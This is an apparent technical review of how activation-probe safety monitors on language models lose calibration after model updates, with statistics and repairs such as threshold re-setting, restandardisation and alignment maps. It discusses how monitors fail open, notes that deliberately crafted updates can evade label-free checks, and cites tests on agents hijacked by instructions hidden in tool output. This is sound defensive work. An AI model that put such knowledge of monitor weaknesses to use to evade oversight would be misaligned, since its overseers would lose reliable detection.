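In the nine LoRA runs, the estimated-rate check had a sensitivity of 0.959 and a specificity of 0.988, while the AUROC-based rule detected 4.3% of the damage. General training on Alpaca damaged fewer than two layers on average, and the estimated-rate check detected only 11% of that damage. After Shire and Kim removed the evaluation prompts that also appeared in the HH-harmless training data, the check's specificity on the six safety runs fell from 0.987 to 0.784, for reasons they do not know.

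About two thirds of the 156 combinations were damaged, which may be far more than a team would see in practice. If only one update in ten damaged the threshold, and each check kept the same sensitivity and specificity, half of the estimated-rate check's flags and about four in five of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test's flags would be false alarms. The team can easily resolve false alarms from the estimated-rate check by scoring a second set of benign prompts.

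### Why similar activations do not guarantee a working threshold

A team might skip the probe altogether and ask whether the two models have similar activations. A common measure is linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let X and Y hold the two models' activations for the same prompts, with one row per prompt, after subtracting each column's mean. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Identical activations give a CKA of 1.

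CKA subtracts the mean activations, which removes any shift that all prompts share. An update can therefore add the same vector to every activation and move every score past the threshold while CKA stays at exactly 1. Rotating all activations together, or multiplying them all by the same number, also leaves CKA unchanged, although either can make a frozen probe fail. CKA doesn't take the probe's direction into account either. It depends mostly on the coordinates with large variation, and the probe may rely on others.

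Shire and Kim found that the lowest CKA at any layer was 0.993 between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, yet the frozen threshold's false-positive rate more than tripled. On Aegis 2.0, the rate rose about 17-fold after Mistral's chat update, but the lowest CKA was still 0.918.

The rotation angles from Tsatsos's study are no better as a check. A shift shared by both kinds of prompt cancels out of the angle, and probes kept their ranking despite rotations of more than 30 degrees. Measuring the angle also requires labelled prompts of both kinds, which a team could use to measure the error rates directly.

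### How many benign prompts are enough

If 10 of 1,000 benign prompts reach the threshold, the 95% interval for the true false-positive rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Ten or more false positives would be very unlikely if the true rate were 0.5%, as would ten or fewer if it were 1.8%. The table gives the 95% interval for other sample sizes.

| Benign prompts | Flags | 95% interval for the true rate |
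|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.7% to 1.3% |

Estimating a 1% rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 prompts. Most teams don't need that precision to notice a doubling, but 200 prompts are too few to estimate the rate by direct count.

Fresh benign prompts add another source of error because the old threshold was set on a sample. Suppose a team set T at the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores, then counted flags among 1,000 new prompts after an update that changed nothing. It would find 20 or more flags about 3% of the time and five or fewer about 15% of the time. The second result looks like a guardrail that has failed open. The team can avoid this mistake by also scoring the new prompts on the old model, since both counts then use the same threshold and prompts. If it reuses the stored prompts instead, it already has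 the old scores.

The estimated-rate check needs fewer prompts than a direct count because every score contributes to the mean and spread. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, a direct count has a standard error of about 31% of the rate. If the scores are normal, the estimate from the mean and spread has a standard error of about 16%, and a direct count would need nearly four times as many prompts to match it. As Shire and Kim predicted, the estimated-rate check separated damaged from undamaged combinations better than the direct count with only 200 prompts. More prompts reduce the sampling error in both methods but not the error from assuming a normal tail, so a team with many thousands of prompts has good reason to count directly.

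The choice of prompts matters as well as their number. After the Qwen and Phi chat updates, the probes raised more false alarms on safe prompts that sound dangerous, and testing only ordinary benign prompts would not have revealed this. A team whose users often ask about medicine or security could keep a separate set of benign prompts on those subjects.

### Measuring missed detections

Benign prompts cannot measure the false-negative rate, because that rate depends only on how harmful prompts score. When Qwen2.5 replaced Qwen2, the probe's detection rate fell by 4.6 percentage points while its false-positive rate hardly changed. Shire and Kim defined damage by the false-positive rate alone, so the sensitivities in the comparison above don't count such losses.

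A sharp fall in the false-positive rate, as with Mistral's v0.2 chat release, is still a warning, but the team can't tell from it how many harmful prompts the probe now misses.

To measure detection, the team runs stored harmful prompts through the updated model and counts how many reach the old threshold. If 148 of 200 do, the detection rate is 74%, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.74 × 0.26 / 200) = 0.061

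or about 6 percentage points either way. Fifty prompts give a margin of 12 points, and 1,000 give about 3. Even 50 would have been enough for the Mistral release, where the number caught would have dropped from about 37 to 18.

Smaller losses are easier to detect if the team scores the same harmful prompts on both models and looks at the ones whose result changed. If the probe catches a share x of the prompts only before the update and a share y only after it, detection falls by x − y, and the margin for n prompts is

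1.96 × √((x + y − (x − y)²) / n)

A 4.6-point loss like Qwen's, measured on 200 prompts, has a margin of error of 2.9 points if the update only removes detections. If the update removes detections on 9.6% of the prompts and adds them on 5%, the margin is 5.3 points and the loss could be due to chance. Using separate sets of 200 prompts before and after the update would give a margin of nearly 9 points.

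A deliberately crafted update can evade the label-free checks, which is another reason to keep labelled harmful prompts. Shire and Kim tested labelled sets of 99, 71 and 47 prompts, one for each of three categories of harm, and raised an alarm if detection in any category fell too far. This check flagged all eight altered models in which a category had lost at least ten points of detection at both the frozen threshold and a re-set one. It gave no false alarms in 603 evaluations of harmless updates, but Shire and Kim had set the alarm limit to ensure this.

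They also designed this check after seeing the models it was meant to flag, so it needs to be tested on new ones. Its estimate of the loss was within a factor of 1.5 of the true loss in only five of nine cases. This is unsurprising, because sets this small give margins of error of about 9 to 13 points at a detection rate of 74%. The sets also protect only the categories they cover, and an attacker who learned the prompts could work around them.

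### Predicting which probes to recheck

A company with many probes may want to know which to check first. Duan trained models to predict how much a probe's AUROC would change, using only information available before anyone evaluates the probe on the updated model. The inputs include the probe's task and layer, the type of update, the probe's accuracy on the old model, the length of its weight vector and the distance between the average harmful and benign activations.

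Simple tables predict much of the change. For example, a table might list the average AUROC change for each combination of update and layer. Duan compared the best of eight such tables with the best learned predictor, testing both on data held out from training. The figures are rank correlations between predicted and actual changes, where 1 is a perfect ordering.

| Left out of training | Best table | Best learned predictor | Difference |
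|---|---|---|---|
| One update at a time | 0.632 | 0.724 | +0.092 |
| One probe task at a time | 0.617 | 0.669 | +0.053 |
| One model at a time | 0.643 | 0.669 | +0.026 |
| One family of updates at a time | 0.581 | 0.717 | +0.136 |

Duan had required an improvement of at least 0.05 in two of the four tests, and the predictor achieved it in three. The exception was the test on an unseen model, which is the situation a team faces when it adopts a new model. The predictor had little chance of doing well on that test, because the benchmark contains only two models. The comparison also slightly favours the learned predictors, because Duan chose the best of 16 combinations of method and inputs but the best of only eight tables.

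Duan used the predictions to choose 30% of the probes for rechecking, and this found up to 38 percentage points more of the large AUROC drops than choosing with a lookup table or at random. Duan recommends the predictor for deciding which probes to recheck first and says it must not replace measurement on the updated model.

The predictor is less useful for stale thresholds, because it predicts a loss of ranking. Even a perfect AUROC predictor would have flagged none of the 11 thresholds that failed in Shire and Kim's tests of released updates, because AUROC hardly changed in any of those cases. Prioritising probes also saves little work when the check uses stored benign prompts, because running the prompts through the updated model once gives the activations for every probe at every layer. A predictor is more useful for probes that judge the model's own answers, because someone has to label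 new answers after each update.

### Thresholds that miss their target without an update

An alarm after an update doesn't prove that the update caused the problem. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao set thresholds on one group of benign cases and measured false alarms on another, without changing the model. Three experiments had enough benign cases to set a threshold. Their probes predicted whether a request was high-stakes, whether a model would refuse a request, and whether an AI agent would carry out malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output.

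Gao set the thresholds higher than the permitted false-positive rate alone required, because he wanted 95% confidence that the true rate would stay below it. A fair comparison therefore uses the rate expected at the chosen threshold, T, rather than the permitted rate. If T is the r-th highest of m benign scores, a new benign case from the same population scores above it with probability r/(m + 1).

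| Experiment | Benign cases used | Permitted rate | Expected rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 5% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 10% | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| Refusals | 372 | 5% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Refusals | 372 | 10% | 7.5% | 8.7% |
| Hijacked agents | 100 | 5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Hijacked agents | 100 | 10% | 5.0% | 18.7% |

The serious failure is in the last row, where the probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, nearly four times the expected rate. A result that bad would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time. The test used different user tasks from those used to set the threshold. A text monitor that used no activations from the agent's model had a similar false alarm rate, 20%, so the new tasks are a more likely cause than anything specific to the probe.

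Each agent case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and a single alarm on a safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the case. If a probe flags a share p of safe attempts independently, it flags at least one of n safe attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten safe attempts and p = 1%, the false alarm rate per case is 9.6%, and it rises to 18.3% if an update doubles p. A team should count false alarms per conversation or per task if its reviewers examine whole conversations or tasks.

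A fourth experiment, on agents that operate a website, had only 23 benign cases, too few to set any threshold at Gao's level of confidence. Even a threshold at the highest benign score needs

m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

cases for a permitted rate of α. That is 29 cases for 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. With 1,000 benign prompts and a permitted rate of 1%, the threshold would have to be at the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth, so the probe would catch fewer harmful prompts.

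New tasks alone nearly quadrupled the expected false-alarm rate in Gao's agent experiment, a larger change than most of the released updates caused in Shire and Kim's tests. If false alarms rise after an update, the team can run the same traffic through the old model. If the rate is just as high there, the traffic has changed, and rolling back the update would not help.

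## What each repair restores

If an update has moved the false-positive rate, the easiest repair is to reset the threshold using benign prompts scored by the updated model. This restores the target false-positive rate but can't improve how well the probe ranks harmful prompts above benign ones, so the share of harmful prompts it catches at that rate still depends on its ranking on the updated model. Other repairs change the probe's input or weights, or convert its scores into new probabilities. The table lists the repairs roughly in order of effort.

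| Repair | Prompts needed | Ranking | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Probability calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-setting the threshold | Benign | Unchanged | Restored | Limited by the ranking | Unchanged |
| Re-centring | Same share of harmful prompts as in training | Unchanged | Partly restored | Moves with the false-positive rate | Restored if all scores shifted equally |
| Restandardisation | Same share of harmful prompts as in training | Can change | Mostly restored | Moves with the false-positive rate | Restored if each coordinate only shifted or stretched |
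| Alignment map | Any, run through both models | Often restored | Often still off target | Depends on the threshold | Not guaranteed |
| Platt scaling | Labelled harmful and benign | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Restored on average |
| Refit probe | Many labelled harmful and benign | Mostly restored | Needs a new threshold | Needs a new threshold | Depends on the new fit |

### Re-setting the threshold

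The team runs its stored benign prompts through the updated model, scores them with the frozen probe and sets the threshold T near the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores, as it did on the old model. It needs the prompts themselves because it can't tell from their old scores where the new ones will fall.

Shire and Kim reset the threshold in their nine first-phase tests. With the 1,000 prompts used to set the old threshold, the false-positive rate was 0.98 to 1.02 times its target. With 1,000 fresh benign prompts, it was 0.96 to 1.02 times the target. Resetting the threshold also worked for their small neural-network probe, whose false-positive rate ended within a factor of two of the target in all nine tests.

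These figures are averages over many random splits of the prompts. A single threshold re-set on ten prompts is less accurate. The good average is also unsurprising, because Shire and Kim tested each new threshold on other prompts from the same dataset.

Detection is harder to predict. After the re-set, the probes caught between 35.1% and 72.1% of harmful prompts. The lowest figure was for Mistral's chat update on Aegis 2.0, where detection fell from 39.6%, as described earlier. Keeping the old threshold there caught more than twice as many harmful prompts but raised far more false alarms. A team that can review more flags might prefer a threshold between the old and new ones.

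When an update lowers the scores, resetting the threshold should recover missed detections. The first phase contains no such case, but Mistral's v0.2 chat release in the second phase is one. With the frozen threshold, the probe caught only 36.5% of harmful prompts. If the two classes' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the probe's AUROC of 0.9733 allows about 66% detection at 1% false positives, so a new threshold would probably recover most of the loss.

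#### Choosing and protecting the benign prompts

The benign prompts must come from the population for which the team set its false-positive target, because a different mix of benign prompts gives a different rate, as in the earlier example with security questions. According to Shire and Kim, *The base case* found this problem in practice. It re-set the threshold to match the old threshold's decisions on benign inputs, which restored the rate only when those inputs came from the population on which the team had validated the old threshold.

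*Beyond AUROC* (2026), a paper on evaluating jailbreak detectors, tests two ways of setting a threshold. One uses 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated instruction dataset, and the other uses real users' prompts from ToxicChat. For each, it measures false positives on separate prompts from the same source. A team that has only curated prompts could also score a sample of reviewed real traffic to see how much the false positive rates differ.

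The team must also protect the reference set from tampering, because a few altered entries can make the new threshold useless.

#### Moving the threshold by mean and spread

The team could also calculate the new threshold from the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores:

new T = μ₁ + (T − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

In the earlier example with a threshold of −0.35, this moves T to about 1.1. The method works only if the scores keep the shape of their distribution. Shire and Kim tried it on a different kind of detector, which scores prompts by similarity. Detection fell to 0.3% or less over a wide range of layers with Qwen2.5, and the false-positive rate was 3 to 55 times its target with Mistral. Setting T to the tenth-highest score takes no more work and requires no assumption about the distribution's shape.

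### Keeping several thresholds on target

Some systems use one score for several actions, such as blocking a prompt at one threshold and sending it to a reviewer at a lower one. The security procedure mentioned earlier, which Berlin (2026) describes in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, keeps the false-positive rate at every such threshold stable. After each release, it converts the detector's raw scores to a fixed scale on which a threshold of 0.30 always gives a 1% false-positive rate and 0.50 always gives 0.1%.

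To build the conversion, Berlin sorts the new detector's scores on n benign examples. He assigns the k-th highest score a false-positive rate of

(k − 0.3175) / (n + 0.365)

This is slightly below k/n because the scores that define a threshold also count towards k. He interpolates between these points and maps the rates to the fixed scale. The conversion uses only benign examples, so a change in attacks doesn't affect it.

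He tested the method on credit-card transactions, building the conversion from 59,706 benign ones and checking it on 139,315 others. The last column in the table comes from his planning rule, n ≈ 4/(r²p), where p is the target rate and r is the acceptable relative error.

| Calibrated score | Target rate | Measured rate | Benign examples needed for ±25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 10.053% | 640 |
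| 0.30 | 1% | 1.023% | 6,400 |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.1005% | 64,000 |
| 0.70 | 0.01% | 0.0093% | 640,000 |

The first three rows are very close to their targets. The fourth is based on only 13 flagged transactions, with a 95% interval of 0.005% to 0.016%. It also conflicts with Berlin's remark that 24 benign transactions in the fitting data share the highest score. If they do, any threshold would flag either no benign transactions or at least 0.04% of them, so the 0.01% rate he gives for the fitting data would be impossible.

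Berlin trained only one detector, so his experiment doesn't compare two releases. Refitting the conversion on each release should work equally well every time if the benign data still resemble the traffic. For a language-model probe, the main obstacle is the number of prompts needed, because a reference set of 1,000 benign prompts gives almost no information about a 0.1% threshold.

The conversion, like a single re-set, does not improve detection. Berlin measures detection separately, at a fixed false-positive rate, to decide whether a new detector is good enough to release.

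### Guarantees for a re-set threshold

Resetting the threshold achieves the target false-positive rate only on average, so the true rate will often be higher. If the threshold T is the tenth-highest of 1,000 benign scores, the true rate has about a 46% chance of exceeding 1%. A team that promises customers a maximum rate needs a stricter threshold.

Tong, Feng and Li (2018) choose the threshold so that the true rate exceeds a permitted rate α with a probability of at most δ. Consider the ideal threshold that flags exactly a share α of all benign prompts. The k-th highest score lies below it only if fewer than k of the n prompts score above it. The probability of exceeding α is therefore

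(sum over j from 0 to k − 1) of C(n, j) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j prompts out of n. With α = 1% and δ = 5%, the formula gives both figures mentioned earlier: a minimum of 299 benign cases, and the fifth-highest score as the threshold for 1,000 prompts, where the probability is 2.9%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* notes that such sample-size requirements predate the monitoring of language models.

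In the earlier example with normal distributions, the stricter threshold lowers detection from 83% to 76%, because the fifth-highest of 1,000 scores gives an average false-positive rate of only 0.5%. With 5,000 prompts, the team could use the 39th-highest score, and detection would be about 81%.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply similar guarantees to monitors that check an answer while the model is writing it. Their monitor raises an alarm as soon as a safety score falls below a threshold, and one alarm on a safe answer counts as a false alarm for the whole answer. They offer two guarantees. The first keeps the false-alarm rate at or below a limit ε on average over possible calibration sets. It allows j false alarms among n safe examples if

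(j + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

With 1,000 examples and a limit of 1%, that permits nine false alarms, almost the same as an ordinary threshold. Tong and colleagues use the second guarantee, which keeps the false alarm rate below the limit with a chosen probability and requires a stricter threshold or more data.

In Schirmer and colleagues' experiments, both kinds of threshold kept false alarms within the limit, but detection depended on the quality of the safety score. A classifier trained for the task caught nearly all harmful answers on one dataset, while a general-purpose safety classifier caught less than 80% on another. They also describe a version that limits missed detections, which would require labelled unsafe examples.

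All these guarantees depend on how the team collects its data. Tong and colleagues assume that the benign examples are drawn independently from the population where the threshold will be used. Schirmer and colleagues assume that the labelled examples are exchangeable with the deployment data, meaning that the order of the pooled examples carries no information. Shire and Kim point out that scores from before the update might not meet either assumption. New scores for benign prompts from the current user population could meet both, until users ask different questions or the model changes again.

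### Re-centring and restandardisation

Instead of moving the threshold, a team can correct the activations before applying the probe. Re-centring subtracts each coordinate's mean on the updated model instead of its old mean. In the earlier two-coordinate example, if the first coordinate's activation and mean both rose by 0.25, re-centring returns the score from 1.8 to 1.2.

Re-centring subtracts the same number from every score, so it cannot change AUROC, and it changes which inputs are flagged in the same way as adding that number to the threshold. It also improves the probabilities by undoing a shift that all scores share, but it cannot undo a change in their spread.

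Restandardisation also replaces the standard deviations. If an update multiplies every activation by k, both the mean and the standard deviation grow by the factor k, so

(kh − km) / (kσ) = (h − m) / σ

and the probe gets exactly its old input. Restandardisation therefore completely undoes a uniform change in activation norm, as well as any separate shift or stretch of each coordinate. It can't undo a rotation that mixes the coordinates.

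Both corrections need a set of prompts with the same share of harmful prompts as the probe's training set. When Shire and Kim restandardised on the training prompts, the false-positive rate was 1.01 to 1.71 times its target in the nine first-phase tests. On the seven Aegis 2.0 updates, the rate differed from its target by no more than the sampling noise of a threshold set on 1,000 prompts.

Restandardisation brought the false-positive rate closer to its target by a factor of about 2.5, averaged over the seven updates. Re-centring the means alone brought it closer by a factor of about two, which is 76% of the full improvement on a logarithmic scale (95% interval 64% to 91%). Shire and Kim could not calculate a meaningful share for five of the individual updates, because the improvement in each was within the noise.

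Another study used re-centring on compressed models. According to Shire and Kim's summary, this reversed most of the fall in the detection rate at the fixed threshold on the study's main layers.

Re-setting the threshold came closer to the target than restandardisation did and needed no harmful prompts. Restandardisation is more useful when a team has several thresholds or uses the probe's probabilities, because it corrects the whole range of scores at once. The team can also restandardise first and then set the threshold on benign prompts.

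### Alignment maps

An alignment map converts the updated model's activations into ones that resemble the old model's. The team runs the same prompts through both models and looks for a matrix A that makes

A(h_new − m_new) + m_old

as close as possible to the old activation, where m_new and m_old are the mean activations. The prompts need no labels, but the team needs either the old model or its stored activations. For 1,000 prompts at one layer of 4,096 coordinates, these take up only about 8 megabytes at 16 bits per number.

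The frozen probe then scores the converted activation. Since the map and the probe are both linear, together they form a new linear probe on the updated model. Its weights are Aᵀ(w/σ), where w/σ is each old weight divided by that coordinate's old standard deviation. An alignment map can therefore repair a ranking, which a new threshold cannot.

Shire and Kim tested ridge maps and orthogonal Procrustes maps. A ridge map can be any matrix, but fitting it penalizes large entries. A Procrustes map can only rotate or reflect the activations, so it leaves the distances between prompts unchanged.

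#### Two results that seem to conflict

Duan tested alignment on 216 combinations of model, probe, update and layer. The probe needed no repair in 105 of them, and the alignment map repaired it in the other 111. Privacy probes, which had lost the most, returned to an AUROC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the repair depended on pairing activations from the same prompts in the two models.

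Shire and Kim applied their maps to the nine first-phase tests, the nine second-phase updates and the nine LoRA runs. They kept the old threshold and counted how often the false-positive rate differed from its target by more than a factor of 1.5.

| | First phase | Second phase | LoRA runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge map, off target | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Procrustes map, off target | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
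| Probes stale by AUROC, either map | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both results can be true because the studies measured different things. Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70, but didn't test whether the old threshold works on the repaired scores. Shire and Kim's probes kept their AUROC throughout, so their experiment doesn't test whether a map can restore a damaged ranking.

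A small error in the map can change the error rates at a fixed threshold without changing AUROC. A ridge map tends to pull its output towards the mean, especially when a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries is fitted to 1,000 prompts. If this shrinks all scores by a fifth towards the benign mean, AUROC in the example with normal distributions stays at 0.99, but the false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.18% and the false-negative rate rises from 17% to 35%. Shrinking the scores by only 6% would put the false-positive rate outside the factor of 1.5.

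Shrinkage remains an unproven explanation for Shire and Kim's result. In an earlier run, they predicted how much each kind of map would shrink the scores and were wrong. Which map performed better also depended on the penalty they used to train the probe.

The ridge map probably damaged some thresholds that had been working. In the second phase, six of the nine false-positive rates stayed within a factor of 1.5 of their old values without any repair, but all nine were off target with the map. The choice of prompts may matter, since those maps used only benign prompts. When Shire and Kim fitted ridge maps on the probe's training prompts and 1,000 additional harmful ones, the result was no worse than leaving the probe alone in any of seven updates.

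Alignment does not always restore the ranking either. Shire and Kim report that in the anonymous study of OLMo-3 and Qwen3, it closed much of the gap between the frozen and refit probes. But sometimes it did not match the refit probe, or did worse than no repair.

A team that uses an alignment map should therefore set a new threshold on the converted scores. This adds almost no work, since the team can score its benign prompts as soon as it has fitted the map.

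### Platt scaling and refitting

Platt scaling repairs probabilities. The team scores labelled harmful and benign prompts on the updated model and finds two numbers, a and c, for which

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(as + c)))

best matches the labels. If an update added 1 to every score, a prompt that used to score 1.2 would now score 2.2, and its probability would rise from 0.77 to 0.90. Platt scaling would find a close to 1 and c close to −1, which returns the probability to 0.77. The result assumes the base rate of the labelled set, so the team still has to correct it for rarer harm in real traffic.

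Platt scaling fits a slope and an intercept to convert the probe's scores into probabilities. If the slope is positive, the scores keep their order, so AUROC doesn't change. A threshold on the raw score still flags the same prompts. If the team instead keeps a fixed cut-off on the probability, the flags change, but the false-positive rate may still miss its target, because the slope and intercept are fitted to all the prompts, while a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate depends on the few benign prompts with the highest scores.

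Duan tried repairs in order of the resources they required and concluded that no probe needed score calibration. But Duan judged success by AUROC, which Platt scaling and other strictly increasing corrections cannot change, so the result doesn't show that the probes' probabilities or thresholds were correct.

Refitting replaces the probe's weights and requires the most labelled data. It is worthwhile when the probe's ranking of examples has deteriorated, as in Duan's experiments, where new probes recovered nearly all of the lost AUROC. In Shire and Kim's tests on updates that turned base models into chat models, refitting raised AUROC in all eight sets of layers, but by a median of only 0.006.

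A refit probe has its own score scale, so the old threshold no longer applies. The team has to set a new one on benign prompts held out from training. It should compare the old and new probes by detection rate at the target false-positive rate, not by AUROC.

### A worked procedure for one update

Suppose a team replaces Mistral's 7B base model with the chat version. The team has stored 1,000 benign and 200 harmful prompts, and its target is 1% false positives. The counts below follow Shire and Kim's averages for this update on Aegis 2.0.

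1. **Score the stored prompts on the updated model.** The team uses the same prompt format as in deployment and keeps the probe and threshold unchanged. On the old model, 10 benign and 79 harmful prompts reached T. Now 151 benign and 158 harmful prompts do.
2. **Re-set the threshold.** The false-positive rate is about 15 times its target, so the team moves T to the tenth-highest benign score. If it has promised a maximum rate of 1%, it uses the fifth-highest.
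3. **Measure detection at the new threshold.** With T at the tenth-highest score, about 70 of the 200 harmful prompts reach it, compared with 79 before the update.
4. **Decide whether 35% detection is enough.** If not, the team tries an alignment map or refits the probe with its stored labelled training prompts. It sets a new threshold for each candidate and compares detection at 1% false positives. If none does clearly better, it can accept more false alarms or add a second detector.
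5. **Test the chosen threshold on fresh benign prompts.** About 10 in 1,000 should reach it, though 15 would be no cause for concern. The team counts sensitive subjects such as medicine and security separately.
6. **Recalibrate the probabilities if anyone uses them.** The team fits Platt scaling on labelled prompts and corrects the result for the base rate in its traffic.
7. **Save the results for the next update.** The team stores the new threshold, all the scores, and the activations of the reference prompts, so that it can fit an alignment map later without keeping the old model.
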